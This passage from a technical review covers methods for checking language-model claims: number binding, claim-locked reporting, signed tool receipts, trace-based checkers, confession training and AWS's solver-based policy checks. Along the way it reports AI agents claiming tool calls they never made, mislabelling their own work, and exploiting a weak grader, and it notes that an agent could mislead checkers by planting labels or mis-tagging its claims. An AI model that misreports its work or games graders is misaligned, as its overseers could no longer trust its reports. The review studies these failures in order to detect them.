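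SymGen has the same limitation. In one of its financial examples, the model referred correctly to several companies' figures and then named the wrong one as the highest.

These errors are common in current systems. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three agents 540 questions about documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One question was how many shares in the games company Take-Two the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which was the holding of one firm in the group, while the group as a whole held 2,854,645.

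Zhu and colleagues checked each number in two ways. The value check tested whether the number's digits and arithmetic matched the cited source. The binding check tested whether the number belonged to the entity, concept, period, unit and scope stated in the answer. The table shows shares of the claims they could score. Its last column covers only questions about Form 13F, on which investment managers report their holdings.

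| Agent | Passed value check | Passed binding check | Right value, wrong binding | The same, Form 13F only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 34.3% |

The value check accepted at least 96% of each agent's claims that had a wrong binding. This rate is high partly because of how the checks are defined. The value check ignores scale, so it passed Claude's "$0.54 million" for an amount of $542, and correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs counts as a binding error. But misread holdings were also a real problem. On questions about a group's combined holding, about 91% of claims passed the value check and fewer than half passed the binding check. These questions covered only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

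The program that scored the agents was hard to get right. Fixing its errors raised Claude's binding score from 70.8% to 93.8% without any change to Claude's answers. When a financial analyst reviewed a sample, the estimated binding score for all three agents together was 88.0%, compared with 90.6% from the program. The program also had reference answers, which a system in ordinary use would not have.

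A PCN entry already contains the indicator, entity, time and unit, which is most of what a binding check needs. The check also needs a way to work out what the sentence means. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) uses a simple checker for papers written by AI research agents. It compares the words around a number with the number's labels in the result files, such as column headings, and requires enough overlap. This would probably catch growth described as inflation, but it would have more trouble telling "growth rose to 5.7%" from "growth fell to 5.7%", because both sentences share the same words with the entry. *Same-Number Citation Swaps* (2026) also considers a figure's sign and status when deciding whether a citation supports it, and checking status might catch the unsupported "projected".

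### Fixing the claim before the model writes

Software can instead fix more of the sentence before the model writes. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called claim-locked reporting. A program first turns statistical results into a list of permitted claims. Each claim has a source, its numbers, a direction such as "increased", and a limit on how strongly the report may state it. Software inserts the numbers and directions, and the model writes only the connecting text.

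One of their examples shows that locking a number alone does not prevent misleading claims about it. An analysis of brain scans from 428 people found 10,041 connections that differed between obese and normal-weight participants. Only 8 remained after adjustment for body mass index, the measure that had defined the two groups. A report that gave 10,041 as the independent effect of obesity would be badly misleading, even though the number is correct. The claim-locked system ties the two counts together and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect".

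Fan and colleagues compared this system with ordinary prose and with a template in which the model chose the values and software wrote them into sentences. Human reviewers read 120 reports from each method, all based on clinical trials with a known direction of effect.

| Method | Direction preserved | Direction reversed | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 103 | 14 | 3 |
| Template, values chosen by the model | 102 | 17 | 1 |
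| Claim-locked | 116 | 0 | 4 |

The template was no better than prose, so having software write the sentence helped little while the model still chose its contents. The zero for claim-locked reporting is less impressive than it looks, because the dataset's human annotators had already supplied the direction and the software only had to copy it. Still, the other methods often failed to preserve the annotated direction.

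Checking finished prose fact by fact could miss these reversals. FActScore, which automatically measures whether a source supports the facts in a text, gave a perfect score to a report that reversed a trial's result, because the report reused the source's numbers. It gave zero to a claim-locked report that correctly described a rise from 2.77 to 5.76.

Claim-locked reporting can only make the kinds of claim that someone has defined in advance for each subject, and the version tested on trials had no entry for a treatment that made no significant difference. In the connecting text of the brain-scan reports, the model still wrote an average of 0.75 strongly worded sentences without a hedge, down from 2.25 with the template. The system also doesn't check the original analysis, so if someone forgets to adjust for body mass index, the software will print 10,041 without flagging the error.

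## Agents' reports checked against records of what they did

Some claims in a language model's output concern what the model itself has just done. These claims are common in agents, systems in which a language model calls tools such as an email search and then reports back. For example, an agent might write, "I searched your mailbox and found three messages from Alice about the deadline." A reader can't tell from the messages in the mailbox whether the agent ran the search.

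A record of a search can be used to check an agent's report of it, provided that something other than the model keeps the record. In most agents, the model only requests tool calls. The surrounding software, called the runtime, makes each call and passes the result back, so it can record which tools ran, their inputs, and what they returned.

### A receipt for each tool call

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a checker called NabaOS that works from such a record. After each tool call, the runtime creates a receipt. For the mailbox search, it would contain:

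| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| ID | A unique identifier for this call |
| Tool name | `email_search` |
| Input hash | A fingerprint of the search terms |
| Output hash | A fingerprint of everything the tool returned |
| Result count | 3 |
| Facts | Sender "Alice", subject "Deadline update" |
| Time and duration | When the call ran and for how long |
| Signature | A code computed from other fields and a secret key |

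A hash is a short string computed from data so that changing the data almost certainly changes the string. The signature is an HMAC, a hash that also depends on a secret key. The runtime holds the key, and the model receives only the tool's output and the receipt's ID. The model therefore can't produce a valid receipt for a search that never ran.

The runtime can catch an invented receipt ID without a signature, because it looks up the ID, finds nothing and rejects the claim. The signature becomes useful when someone might alter the stored receipts, or when the receipts are sent to another program for checking.

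According to the text, changing the result count invalidates the signature, but the printed formula covers only the ID, the tool name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the result count and the facts, the two fields that the checker compares with the model's claims. Someone with access to the stored receipts could therefore change a result count from 3 to 5, and the signature would still be valid. The output hash would reveal the change only if the checker still had the original output and recounted the messages. Adding both fields to the formula would fix this, and the code may already include them.

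Basu offers receipts as an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output without anyone rerunning the model. Such proofs take minutes per query, while NabaOS adds less than 15 milliseconds. They also don't show whether the model's account of its actions is true, since a model that runs exactly as specified can still report a search it never ran.

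### What each tag lets the runtime check

After its answer, the model must list its factual claims, tag each one with the kind of evidence behind it, and give the ID of the relevant receipt. The tags come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classified the sources of knowledge. The table's last column gives invented examples of claims that would still pass.

| Tag | Example | Check | What still passes |
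|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | "Alice sent you 3 emails" | The receipt exists, its signature is valid, and the count and facts match | A misleading paraphrase of something outside the facts field |
| Inferred | "Alice seems worried about the deadline" | The emails behind the inference exist | "Alice seems delighted about the deadline" |
| Reported | "Rates will rise, according to Reuters" | The agent fetched a Reuters page | The same claim when the page predicts a fall |
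| Absent | "No emails matched" | The result count is zero | A search for "Alcie" |
| Ungrounded | A claim with no tool evidence | None; the runtime flags it | Nothing, because every such claim gets a flag |

A sixth tag covers analogies and comparisons, but the step-by-step protocol includes no check for it.

Only the first check comes close to testing support as this report defines it. The check for inferences confirms only that there was something to infer from, so the reader still has to judge the inference. For claims of absence, confirming that a patient's record mentions no allergy meant reading all 40 notes. A receipt with a count of zero is quick to check, but it supports only the narrower claim that this search found nothing.

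Even an observed claim can include details that its receipt doesn't support. If an agent reports "three messages from Alice about the deadline", the runtime can confirm the number and the sender. It can confirm "about the deadline" only to the extent that the facts field covers the messages' topic, and each tool's code determines what goes into that field.

The model writes the tags. About 92% of Claude's answers included them, compared with 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models. NabaOS treats an answer without tags as entirely ungrounded. Some checks work without tags, such as comparing a number in the answer with the result count.

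### How many injected errors NabaOS caught

To test NabaOS, Basu wrote 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. In 1,200 of them, a correct answer had been edited to contain one of six types of error, with 200 cases of each. The other 600 had no error. The table compares NabaOS with a classifier that uses only features of the answer, such as the number of claims in it.

| Injected error | Caught by NabaOS | Caught by the classifier |
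|---|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| Wrong fact, such as the sender | 89.1% | 68% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Web source the agent never fetched | 78.4% | 58% |

Overall, NabaOS reportedly caught 91% of the errors and raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers. The classifier caught 68% and raised false alarms on 10%.

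These figures seem inconsistent. The six types are equally common, so their rates should average to the overall 91%, but they average 87.2%. With 200 cases of each type, every rate should also be a multiple of 0.5%, but none is. Averaging over repeated runs could explain the decimals but not the gap in the averages, and Basu mentions no repeats. It is also odd that the lookup missed 5.8% of invented calls, since it only had to find that they had no receipt.

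The errors were also simple, such as "5 emails" when the tool had returned three. Basu, the sole author, acknowledges that real errors may be subtler. The method's main weakness is that it depends on the model to tag its claims honestly. If a model labels an inference as an observation, the runtime has only the wording to go on, and a model that did this consistently could avoid the check for inferences entirely. The runtime could still detect invented calls and wrong counts.

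Claims marked "fully verified" were correct 98.7% of the time, and ungrounded claims were correct 71.2% of the time. Discarding every ungrounded claim would therefore remove many true ones, as usually happens when a system rejects whatever it can't verify.

### Evidence that needs the right kind of pointer

NabaOS checks what the agent reports, but not the state its actions leave in the apps it uses. If the agent tries to save a summary of Alice's messages and the notes app returns "success" without storing anything, the receipt would still support the claim that the agent saved the summary.

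*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a checker that assesses whether an agent's work meets each item on a list of criteria. Sauron compares the trace (the full log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results) with the final state (the files and stored values that exist once the agent has finished).

In the running example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a savings report. The agent replies only that it has done so. One criterion requires the report's total for Amazon purchases to match the account data. The report gives $1,147, but the account lookup in the trace returned $1,832.48, so the report fails the criterion.

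A model called the investigator does the searching, and it could itself make unsupported claims. Sauron therefore requires each of its claims to have an evidence type and a locator, a pointer to the place that supposedly proves it. The type determines which locators are valid. There are twelve types, including these:

| Claim about | Required locator |
|---|---|
| A stored value | The path to that value in the final state |
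| The order of two events | Exactly two different event identifiers |
| A tool that the agent never called | The tool's name, marked as absent |
| A conflict between the trace and the final state | A reference to each side |

A program first rejects any claim with the wrong kind of locator. For the remaining claims, it fetches the material at the cited location. If the claim is exact, such as "the savings goal is $20,000", the program compares the values. Otherwise, a separate model call judges whether the material fully supports the claim. This call sees only the claim and the fetched material, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. The investigator receives a reason for each rejection. It can settle a criterion only by citing claims that have passed, and Sauron fails any criterion still undecided when its budget runs out.

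The investigator can't show that the agent didn't do something, such as send an email, by reporting that its own search of the trace found nothing, because it may have searched badly. The program has to check every recorded tool call, and even then it establishes only that the log contains no call to the named tool.

### What the trace and the final state add

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 personal-assistant tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out. Human annotators had judged the agent's work against 2,586 criteria and found that it failed roughly 30% of them. The table compares Sauron with two other checkers that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

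| Checker | What it could inspect | Failed criteria it accepted | Met criteria it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | The agent's reply | 131 | 557 |
| Gandalf | The reply and final state | 43 | 78 |
| Sauron | The reply, final state and trace | 21 | 44 |

The false acceptance rates are about 17%, 6% and 3%. The checkers differ in more than their access to evidence, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the records. A separate test on 860 decisions comes closer to doing so. Without access to the trace, Sauron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.96 to 0.81.

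A second benchmark contained 637 pairs of runs, with a fault injected into one run of each pair. Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean runs. Gandalf caught 74% and raised false alarms on 7%, even when given the full trace. The difference was largest where the trace and the final state disagreed. When a tool reported saving a value that was missing from the final state, Sauron made no errors on balance. Gandalf had both records but did not compare them properly, and it raised slightly more alarms on clean runs than on faulty ones.

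On 117 recorded runs from other agents, Sauron found 73% of the places where human annotators had marked an error, and it identified both the place and the type of error for 44% of the marked errors. On 31 software-engineering runs, these figures fell to 43% and 10%. The other checkers did worse on both sets. Sauron's results here aren't directly comparable with the 97%, but they suggest that real errors are much harder to find than errors planted by researchers.

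It is hard to tell how much the typed locators contribute, because every version of Sauron the researchers tested kept the rules about locators. Sauron's F1 score didn't change when they turned off the mechanical comparisons and sent every claim to the model for judgment. It fell by 0.03 when they turned off the model's judgment. The locators do make each verdict easy to audit, since a person can open the cited event or file.

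Of Sauron's 65 disagreements with the annotators, 62 were about how to read the criterion. For example, one criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026, and Sauron failed a report that left out the year. In a more worrying case, Sauron accepted a project milestone labelled "LLC filed" as proof that someone had filed the company's paperwork. An agent that can write to the final state can create such labels. Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that text written by the agent can mislead the model-based checks, and they didn't test Sauron against an agent trained to exploit it.

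### Binding a claim to the run that produced it

Sauron assumes that the records it receives come from the same run. If an agent runs every day, a software bug or a person acting deliberately could pair Monday's answer and citation with Tuesday's log. Each record would be genuine, but the log would not describe the run that produced the answer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, address this with a receipt that ties the parts together. It records the exact position of the claim within the agent's output, the exact passage cited as evidence, the version of the source, and the sequence of events up to the answer. Software hashes each part and then hashes the results together:

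*D* = SHA256(label ‖ execution ‖ claim ‖ position ‖ evidence ‖ source version)

Here ‖ means joining strings end to end, SHA256 is a standard hash function, and the label identifies the type of receipt. To verify a receipt, a program extracts the claim from its recorded position, reopens the source, and recomputes everything. Moving the claim to another run changes the execution part, so the recomputed *D* no longer matches the stored one.

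The program caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap one part for another. When the researchers moved a claim from one answer to another, the combined receipt caught the change 99% of the time. A citation stored alongside an ordinary log caught it 18% of the time, or 23% with a shared run number added.

None of this shows that the evidence supports the claim, and Hu and colleagues deliberately report the two results separately. In one test, they made nine kinds of structural change to 16 valid receipts, such as altering a quotation or reordering events, and the program rejected all 144 altered versions. They also wrote 16 unsupported claims that each had at least half of their words in the cited passage, enough to pass a simple test of support, and the program accepted all of them.

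Better tests of support accepted fewer unsupported claims but still let some through. On 384 pairs of claims and passages judged by human annotators, the word-overlap rule accepted 32.3% of the unsupported claims. Adding rules to catch mismatched numbers, names and dates, and conflicting words such as "red" and "blue", lowered this to 7.3%. On kinds of error held back during development, the improved rules accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims and a language model acting as judge accepted 12.5%.

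Receipts also did little on their own to stop agents from making unsupported claims. In a test with a working agent, the false acceptance rate was 28.8% without receipts and 25.2% with a receipt for the final answer. It fell to 6.2% when the system also used the improved rules and stopped searching once it found support. Reporting only that 99.9% of the receipts could be replayed successfully would be very misleading about how reliable the answers were.

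The design also relies on the software that records the events. SHA256 uses no secret key, so anyone who can replace both the record and the stored hash can make them match. The hash protects the record only if it is stored where someone who can change the record can't change the hash.

### Receipts signed by the service

The company that runs an agent usually controls both the runtime and its logs. NabaOS doesn't help if the company has a reason to hide a mistake or an attacker has taken over its systems, because the secret key is on the same machines.

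In Figuera (2026), *Notarized Agents*, the service that the agent calls signs the receipt instead, which for the mailbox search would be the email provider. Under Figuera's protocol, Sello, the provider encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it. The provider also signs the receipt with its own key and publishes it in a public log designed to make later changes detectable. The owner can find the receipts for the agent's calls without relying on the company that runs the agent.

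This protects against a dishonest operator, but the receipt contains less information. It gives the type of action, the time, whether the call succeeded, and hashes of the input and output. The owner can confirm that a search took place, but can't recover the count of 3 from a hash. To check the count, the owner needs the original output, whose hash must match the one in the receipt. The provider could include the count in an optional field.

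A missing receipt could mean that the agent never ran the search, that the provider doesn't issue receipts, or that the operator of the public log left the receipt out of its reply. Figuera notes that a log could return ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would pass every check. An agent could also act through a service that issues no receipts, and the provider could collude with the operator to sign false ones.

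The experiments used a simulated log on a laptop and measured only speed and size. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, verifying one took about 0.28, and each occupied 467 bytes. The experiments did not test whether receipts help anyone catch false claims. The larger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts, and Figuera puts current adoption at zero.

### Asking the model to confess

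A developer can also ask the model what it did wrong. This requires no outside record, but the model's report may be false. In Bronder's experiment with missing table cells, Qwen3-32B sometimes reported an answer as "established" without having made the lookup needed to settle it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train models to report on themselves truthfully. After the model has answered, a system message asks for a confession with three parts:

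1. a list of the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met;
2. an analysis of whether the answer met each one;
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score has no effect on the reward for the answer, so admitting to a broken rule doesn't lower the answer's reward. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior.

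In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. The third sentence was labelled "(12)" but contained 20 words. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement. A word-counting program would also have caught the error, but someone would have had to think of writing it.

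Averaged across the tests, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. The share of violations that went unreported therefore depends on how often the model broke an instruction. If it did so in half of its answers, it hid or missed about 9% of its violations, and if it did so in a tenth, 44%. The published summary doesn't give the overall violation rate, so it can't be used to calculate the false acceptance rate as this report defines it.

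In a second, more encouraging experiment, the researchers trained a model with a weak grader that was easy to fool, and used the same grader for the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its answers, which got worse by a stronger evaluator's standards, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI suggests that telling the truth is generally easier than inventing a consistent story that gets past the grader. This is plausible for the tasks tested, but the company describes the work as a small-scale proof of concept and doesn't know whether the result will hold with more training.

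When the model failed to confess a violation, it usually hadn't recognized it, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it didn't know it had made a mistake. This seriously limits the use of confessions for catching unsupported claims. An agent that misreads five results as three won't know to confess the error, but checking its report against a receipt exposes it immediately.

### Which errors each method can reach

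Suppose the agent reports that it searched the mailbox, found three messages from Alice and saved a summary. The table shows how each method would handle five possible faults. Its entries are based on the methods' designs, not on a test on shared tasks.

| Fault | Runtime's receipt | Trace and final state | Service's receipt | Confession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search never ran | Caught | Caught | Suspected, because no receipt appears | Caught if the model admits it |
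| The search found five messages | Caught | Caught | Caught if the owner has the original output | Caught if the model noticed |
| The notes app reported success but saved nothing | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| The operator altered its logs | Missed | Missed | Caught, if the service is honest | Missed |
| The model guessed which of two Alices the user meant | Missed | Missed unless a criterion covers it | Missed | Caught if the model admits it |

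The last fault is the best argument for confessions. The records show no problem, since the search ran, the count was right and the summary exists. Only the model's reasoning could show that it had been unsure, and the model is asked to report such uncertainty in the third part of a confession.

Developers can also check the methods against each other. If a confession states that the agent opened all three messages, the runtime can search its records for the three calls that opened them. A developer could use such checks to measure how often the model leaves out a violation that appears in the records. The result might not apply to claims that the records can't verify, particularly if the model had learned during training which of its statements the software could check.

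## Answers about company rules checked by a logic solver

Records can show what an agent did, but some answers aren't in any record. If an employee asks a chatbot whether she can take parental leave, the answer depends on how the company's rules apply to her case, so a checker has to apply them too.

Amazon Web Services sells a tool called Automated Reasoning checks. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, where they call it ARc. Language models translate a company's policy into logical rules and the chatbot's answer into a logical claim, and a program called a solver tests whether the claim follows from the rules. The solver's test is exact, but the translations can contain errors that the solver can't detect.

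### From a policy document to typed rules

ARc splits the policy document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. Every variable has a type: true or false, a whole number, a decimal number, or one value from a fixed list. In an example from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, full-time employees with more than 12 months of service can take parental leave:

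`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The notation is SMT-LIB, a standard language for logic that puts each operator before the things it connects. The arrow means "if … then".

Software then combines the rules from all the passages. Different passages may use different names for the same variable, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, so the software compares variables by cosine similarity and merges those that seem to mean the same thing. If it fails to merge two names for the same thing, the solver can't connect the rules that use them, and correct answers look undetermined. If it merges variables that mean different things, the solver may "prove" something false.

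Each variable also has a plain English description, which the models use when they translate an answer. AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description is only "How long the employee has worked", a model may translate "2 years" incorrectly. A better description includes an instruction to convert years to months. AWS also advises adding a value such as OTHER or NONE to a fixed list that might not cover every case, for the same reason that a schema needs an abstention value.

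### What the solver does

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver looks for values of the variables that make all the formulas in a set true at once. The theories are subjects, such as arithmetic, that the solver has built in. The solver returns suitable values if it finds them, and reports that the formulas are unsatisfiable if it establishes that none exist. It can also run out of time, which AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns may happen with exponents or irrational numbers. An earlier version of the ARc paper, by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) under the same title, identifies the solver as Z3, a widely used program from Microsoft.

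ARc can check whether a conclusion must be true by having the solver look for a case in which it is false. Suppose the employee works full-time and has been there for 18 months, and the chatbot tells her she is eligible. The solver takes the rule and these two facts, adds "she is not eligible", and searches for values that fit. There are none, because the rule makes her eligible, so the chatbot's conclusion follows. This is the same idea as trying every value of the missing cell in Bronder's tables, but the solver can also handle a decimal number with infinitely many possible values because it doesn't have to try them one by one.

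Let *M* be the policy's rules, *P* the premises (the facts of the case as stated in the conversation) and *C* the conclusion. Four of ARc's seven findings depend on whether any values satisfy *M* and *P* when *C* is true, and whether any do when *C* is false. In the table, ⊨ means "entails" and ¬ means "not".

| *C* can be true | *C* can be false | Finding | Condition in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
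| No | No | Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* |
| No | Yes | Invalid | *M* and *P* ⊨ ¬*C* |
| Yes | No | Valid | *M* and *P* ⊨ *C* |
| Yes | Yes | Satisfiable | *M* and *P* entail neither *C* nor ¬*C* |

ARc must rule out Impossible before it can report Valid. When the premises contradict the rules, no values satisfy both, so no values satisfy both with *C* false. Every conclusion would then meet the condition for Valid.

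ARc returns the other three findings when it has no translation it can use. It returns NoTranslations when the models could not express the text in the policy's variables, TranslationAmbiguous when they disagreed about its meaning, and TooComplex when the text or its translation was too long.

An Impossible finding often means there is an error in the rules. An and colleagues tested a refund policy from Ryanair, which says early on that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later passage lists exceptions, including passengers who were denied boarding. ARc had turned the two passages into separate rules, one that denied such a passenger a refund and one that granted it. A reader knows that the exception overrides the general statement, but in this logic both rules always apply, so they contradict each other until someone writes the exception into the general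 rule.

### A visitor with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate ARc with an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits, which are worth $1 each but cost 60 cents and come in packs of five. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. A 10% tax applies to "the final expense".

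A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and a chatbot replies, "No, $35.40 is not enough."

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Cost of the credits | $0 | $9.00 |
| Total before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
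| Total with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short, but with 15 she can get in and keep 6 cents. No other number of credits works, since 10 credits bring the total to $37.54 and 20 would cover more than half of the fee.

ARc translates the chatbot's answer into `(not isEntryAllowed)`, with the visitor's age group, the season and her budget as premises. The premises don't specify how many credits she buys. The solver finds one case where she buys three packs and gets in, and another where she buys none and doesn't. ARc therefore returns the finding Satisfiable and does not approve the answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both labeled the same answer valid. Each calculated $35.75 and ruled out credits because they would reduce the discount.

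Even in this showcase, the verdict depends on how the models translated the text. They applied the tax to the $32.125 that the visitor pays. If "the final expense" meant the $38.125 fee instead, the total with credits would be $35.94, no way of paying would fit her budget, and "not enough" would be valid.

The result "satisfiable" is also lenient toward the chatbot's answer. In ordinary English, "$35.40 is not enough" means that no permitted way of paying will work, which is false on ARc's reading of the tax. The translation makes only the weaker claim that this visitor doesn't get in, and leaves open how many credits she buys. The stronger claim needs the phrase "for every number of credits", which ARc's version of SMT-LIB can't express. An and colleagues left out such expressions because policy documents rarely need statements this complex.

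ARc would also not approve the correct answer, "Yes, you can visit", because it too is true in one case and false in the other. For approval, the chatbot would have to say "Yes, if you buy 15 credits". This strictness is probably one reason ARc rejects so many correct answers.

### Translating the same answer three times

ARc tries to catch bad translations through redundant translation, in which three language models translate each answer independently and the solver compares the results. Comparing the text would not show whether the translations agree, because two models can write the same claim in different ways.

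Each translation *T* is a list of claims of the form "if *P*, then *C*". The confidence score of a claim is the share of the translations that entail it:

confidence(*P*, *C*) = (number of translations *T* with *T* ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*) and *T* ⊭ ¬*P*) / (number of translations)

The second condition excludes translations that rule out *P*, because they would imply "if *P*, then *C*" for any *C*. If two models translate the chatbot's answer as "entry not allowed" and the third as "entry allowed", the first claim scores 2/3 and the second 1/3. By default, ARc requires 3/3 and reports anything lower as TranslationAmbiguous.

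The score measures agreement, and models can agree on a mistake. All three read the same variable descriptions, so a misleading description could lead them all to record "2 years" as 2 months. They also use the same set of rules when translating answers, so their agreement can't reveal an error in the rules.

In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how well agreement identifies faithful translations in a separate set of logic problems. They counted a translation as faithful if it was logically equivalent to a reference version, which they tested by having Z3 search for values that satisfied either version but not the other. The hard cases were unfaithful translations that gave the same solver verdict as the reference, such as one with ">" reversed to "<".

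On 950 translations, voting among five samples scored 0.863 on AUROC, the probability that a faithful translation gets a higher score than an unfaithful one, with ties counted as half. A 27-billion-parameter model that Singh and colleagues trained to recognise unfaithful translations scored 0.961. Some of the test problems also appeared in its training data under other labels, but it still scored 0.955 without them. The team works at AWS and Case Western Reserve University, and four of them also co-wrote the ARc paper. Their result suggests that ARc could check its translations more accurately than by voting.

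### What 99.4% soundness means

An and colleagues tested ARc on questions about 59 policy documents from ConditionalQA, a public dataset in which answers often hold only under stated conditions. They kept 377 right answers and created most of the wrong ones by editing right answers, for example by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. Together with 14 questions that the documents couldn't answer, the wrong answers made 186 cases that a checker should reject. They ran all 563 cases three times, for 1,689 decisions. No one had corrected the rules that ARc extracted from the documents.

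The table compares ARc with language models that read the policy document and judged the answer directly, and with LINC, an older system that also translates text into logic.

| Checker | Right answers approved, of 1,131 | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | "Soundness" | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 5.6% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 6.8% |
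| ARc, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 7.8% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 7.3% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

The paper's "soundness" is a rate, not the logical property defined earlier:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

ARc's strictest setting scores 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The denominator includes every right answer and every refusal, so a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. A checker that approved everything would score 67% here, because a third of the answers are wrong. The same checker would score 99% and meet AWS's target on a chatbot that was wrong only 1% of the time.

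An and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that companies with thousands of conversations a day want to know how often a request will lead to a wrong approval. They acknowledge that it rewards abstention, so they also report recall. Their argument is reasonable for the company, but a customer who receives an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong, which was about one in 18 in this test.

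If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, and ARc kept the same false acceptance rate (1.8%) and recall (14.9%), about 0.6% of the answers it approved would be wrong. ARc would still fail to approve 85% of the correct answers.

AWS's advertising is harder to defend. AWS announced the product in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) and still promised "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), it specified accuracy "at detecting correct responses". Most readers would take that to mean that ARc recognises nearly all correct responses, but in the paper its strictest setting recognised 14.9% of them. Accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%. The 99% probably refers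 to the paper's soundness.

### Whether the solver beats a model judge

With a single translation, ARc did no better than the model judges. About 8% of its approvals were wrong, the same share as for Sonnet 4.5 alone, and it approved fewer correct answers.

Redundant translation helped, because requiring three translations to agree removed a larger share of the wrong approvals (17 of 27) than of the right ones (148 of 317). ARc's low recall comes mainly from other causes, since ARc with one translation had already failed to approve 814 of the 1,131 right answers.

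ARc's remaining advantage over the judges is small. If a company randomly discarded half of the approvals on which three model judges agreed, it would keep on average 183 right approvals and 15 wrong ones, for a soundness of 99.1%. That would also meet AWS's target and nearly match ARc's result when two of three translations agree. In ARc's strictest setting, 5.6% of approvals are wrong, compared with 7.6% after the random discarding, but this difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

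The judges have also improved faster than ARc. In the 2025 version, which used a slightly smaller test set, Bayless and colleagues reported false acceptance rates of 15.6% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 2.5% for ARc. In the later version, the rates were 6.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.8% for ARc.

Some of the benefit may come from the explicit rules rather than the solver. Bayless and colleagues gave three model judges the rules that ARc had extracted, but not the original document. The judges approved 259 right answers and 18 wrong ones, compared with 163 and 13 for ARc, so about 7% of approvals were wrong in both cases. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which reviews contracts against company policies, similarly reports that rewriting a vague policy as a more explicit rule raised a model's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%.

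LINC approved only one wrong answer, but An and colleagues prefer ARc because it approved more than twice as many right answers and failed to formalize only 5 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 696 for LINC.

All but one of the paper's authors work for AWS, which sells the system, and the edited dataset is not public. The paper reports no audit of the dataset's labels, so some of the ten wrong approvals could be correct answers labelled as wrong. For instance, removing a condition from an answer doesn't make it wrong if the condition was redundant. An and colleagues also acknowledge that the edited answers may not resemble the errors chatbots make.

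No independent benchmark of the product seems to exist. Arroyo's *Amazon Bedrock Automated Reasoning Checks* is only a hands-on demonstration, and Arroyo belongs to AWS's Community Builders programme.

### Revising the answer or the policy

ARc lists the rules responsible for each Valid or Invalid finding, so an outsider could repeat the proof with other software. For a Satisfiable finding, it gives one case where the answer is right and one where it is wrong. In the park example, the chatbot receives two cases showing that its answer depends on credits.

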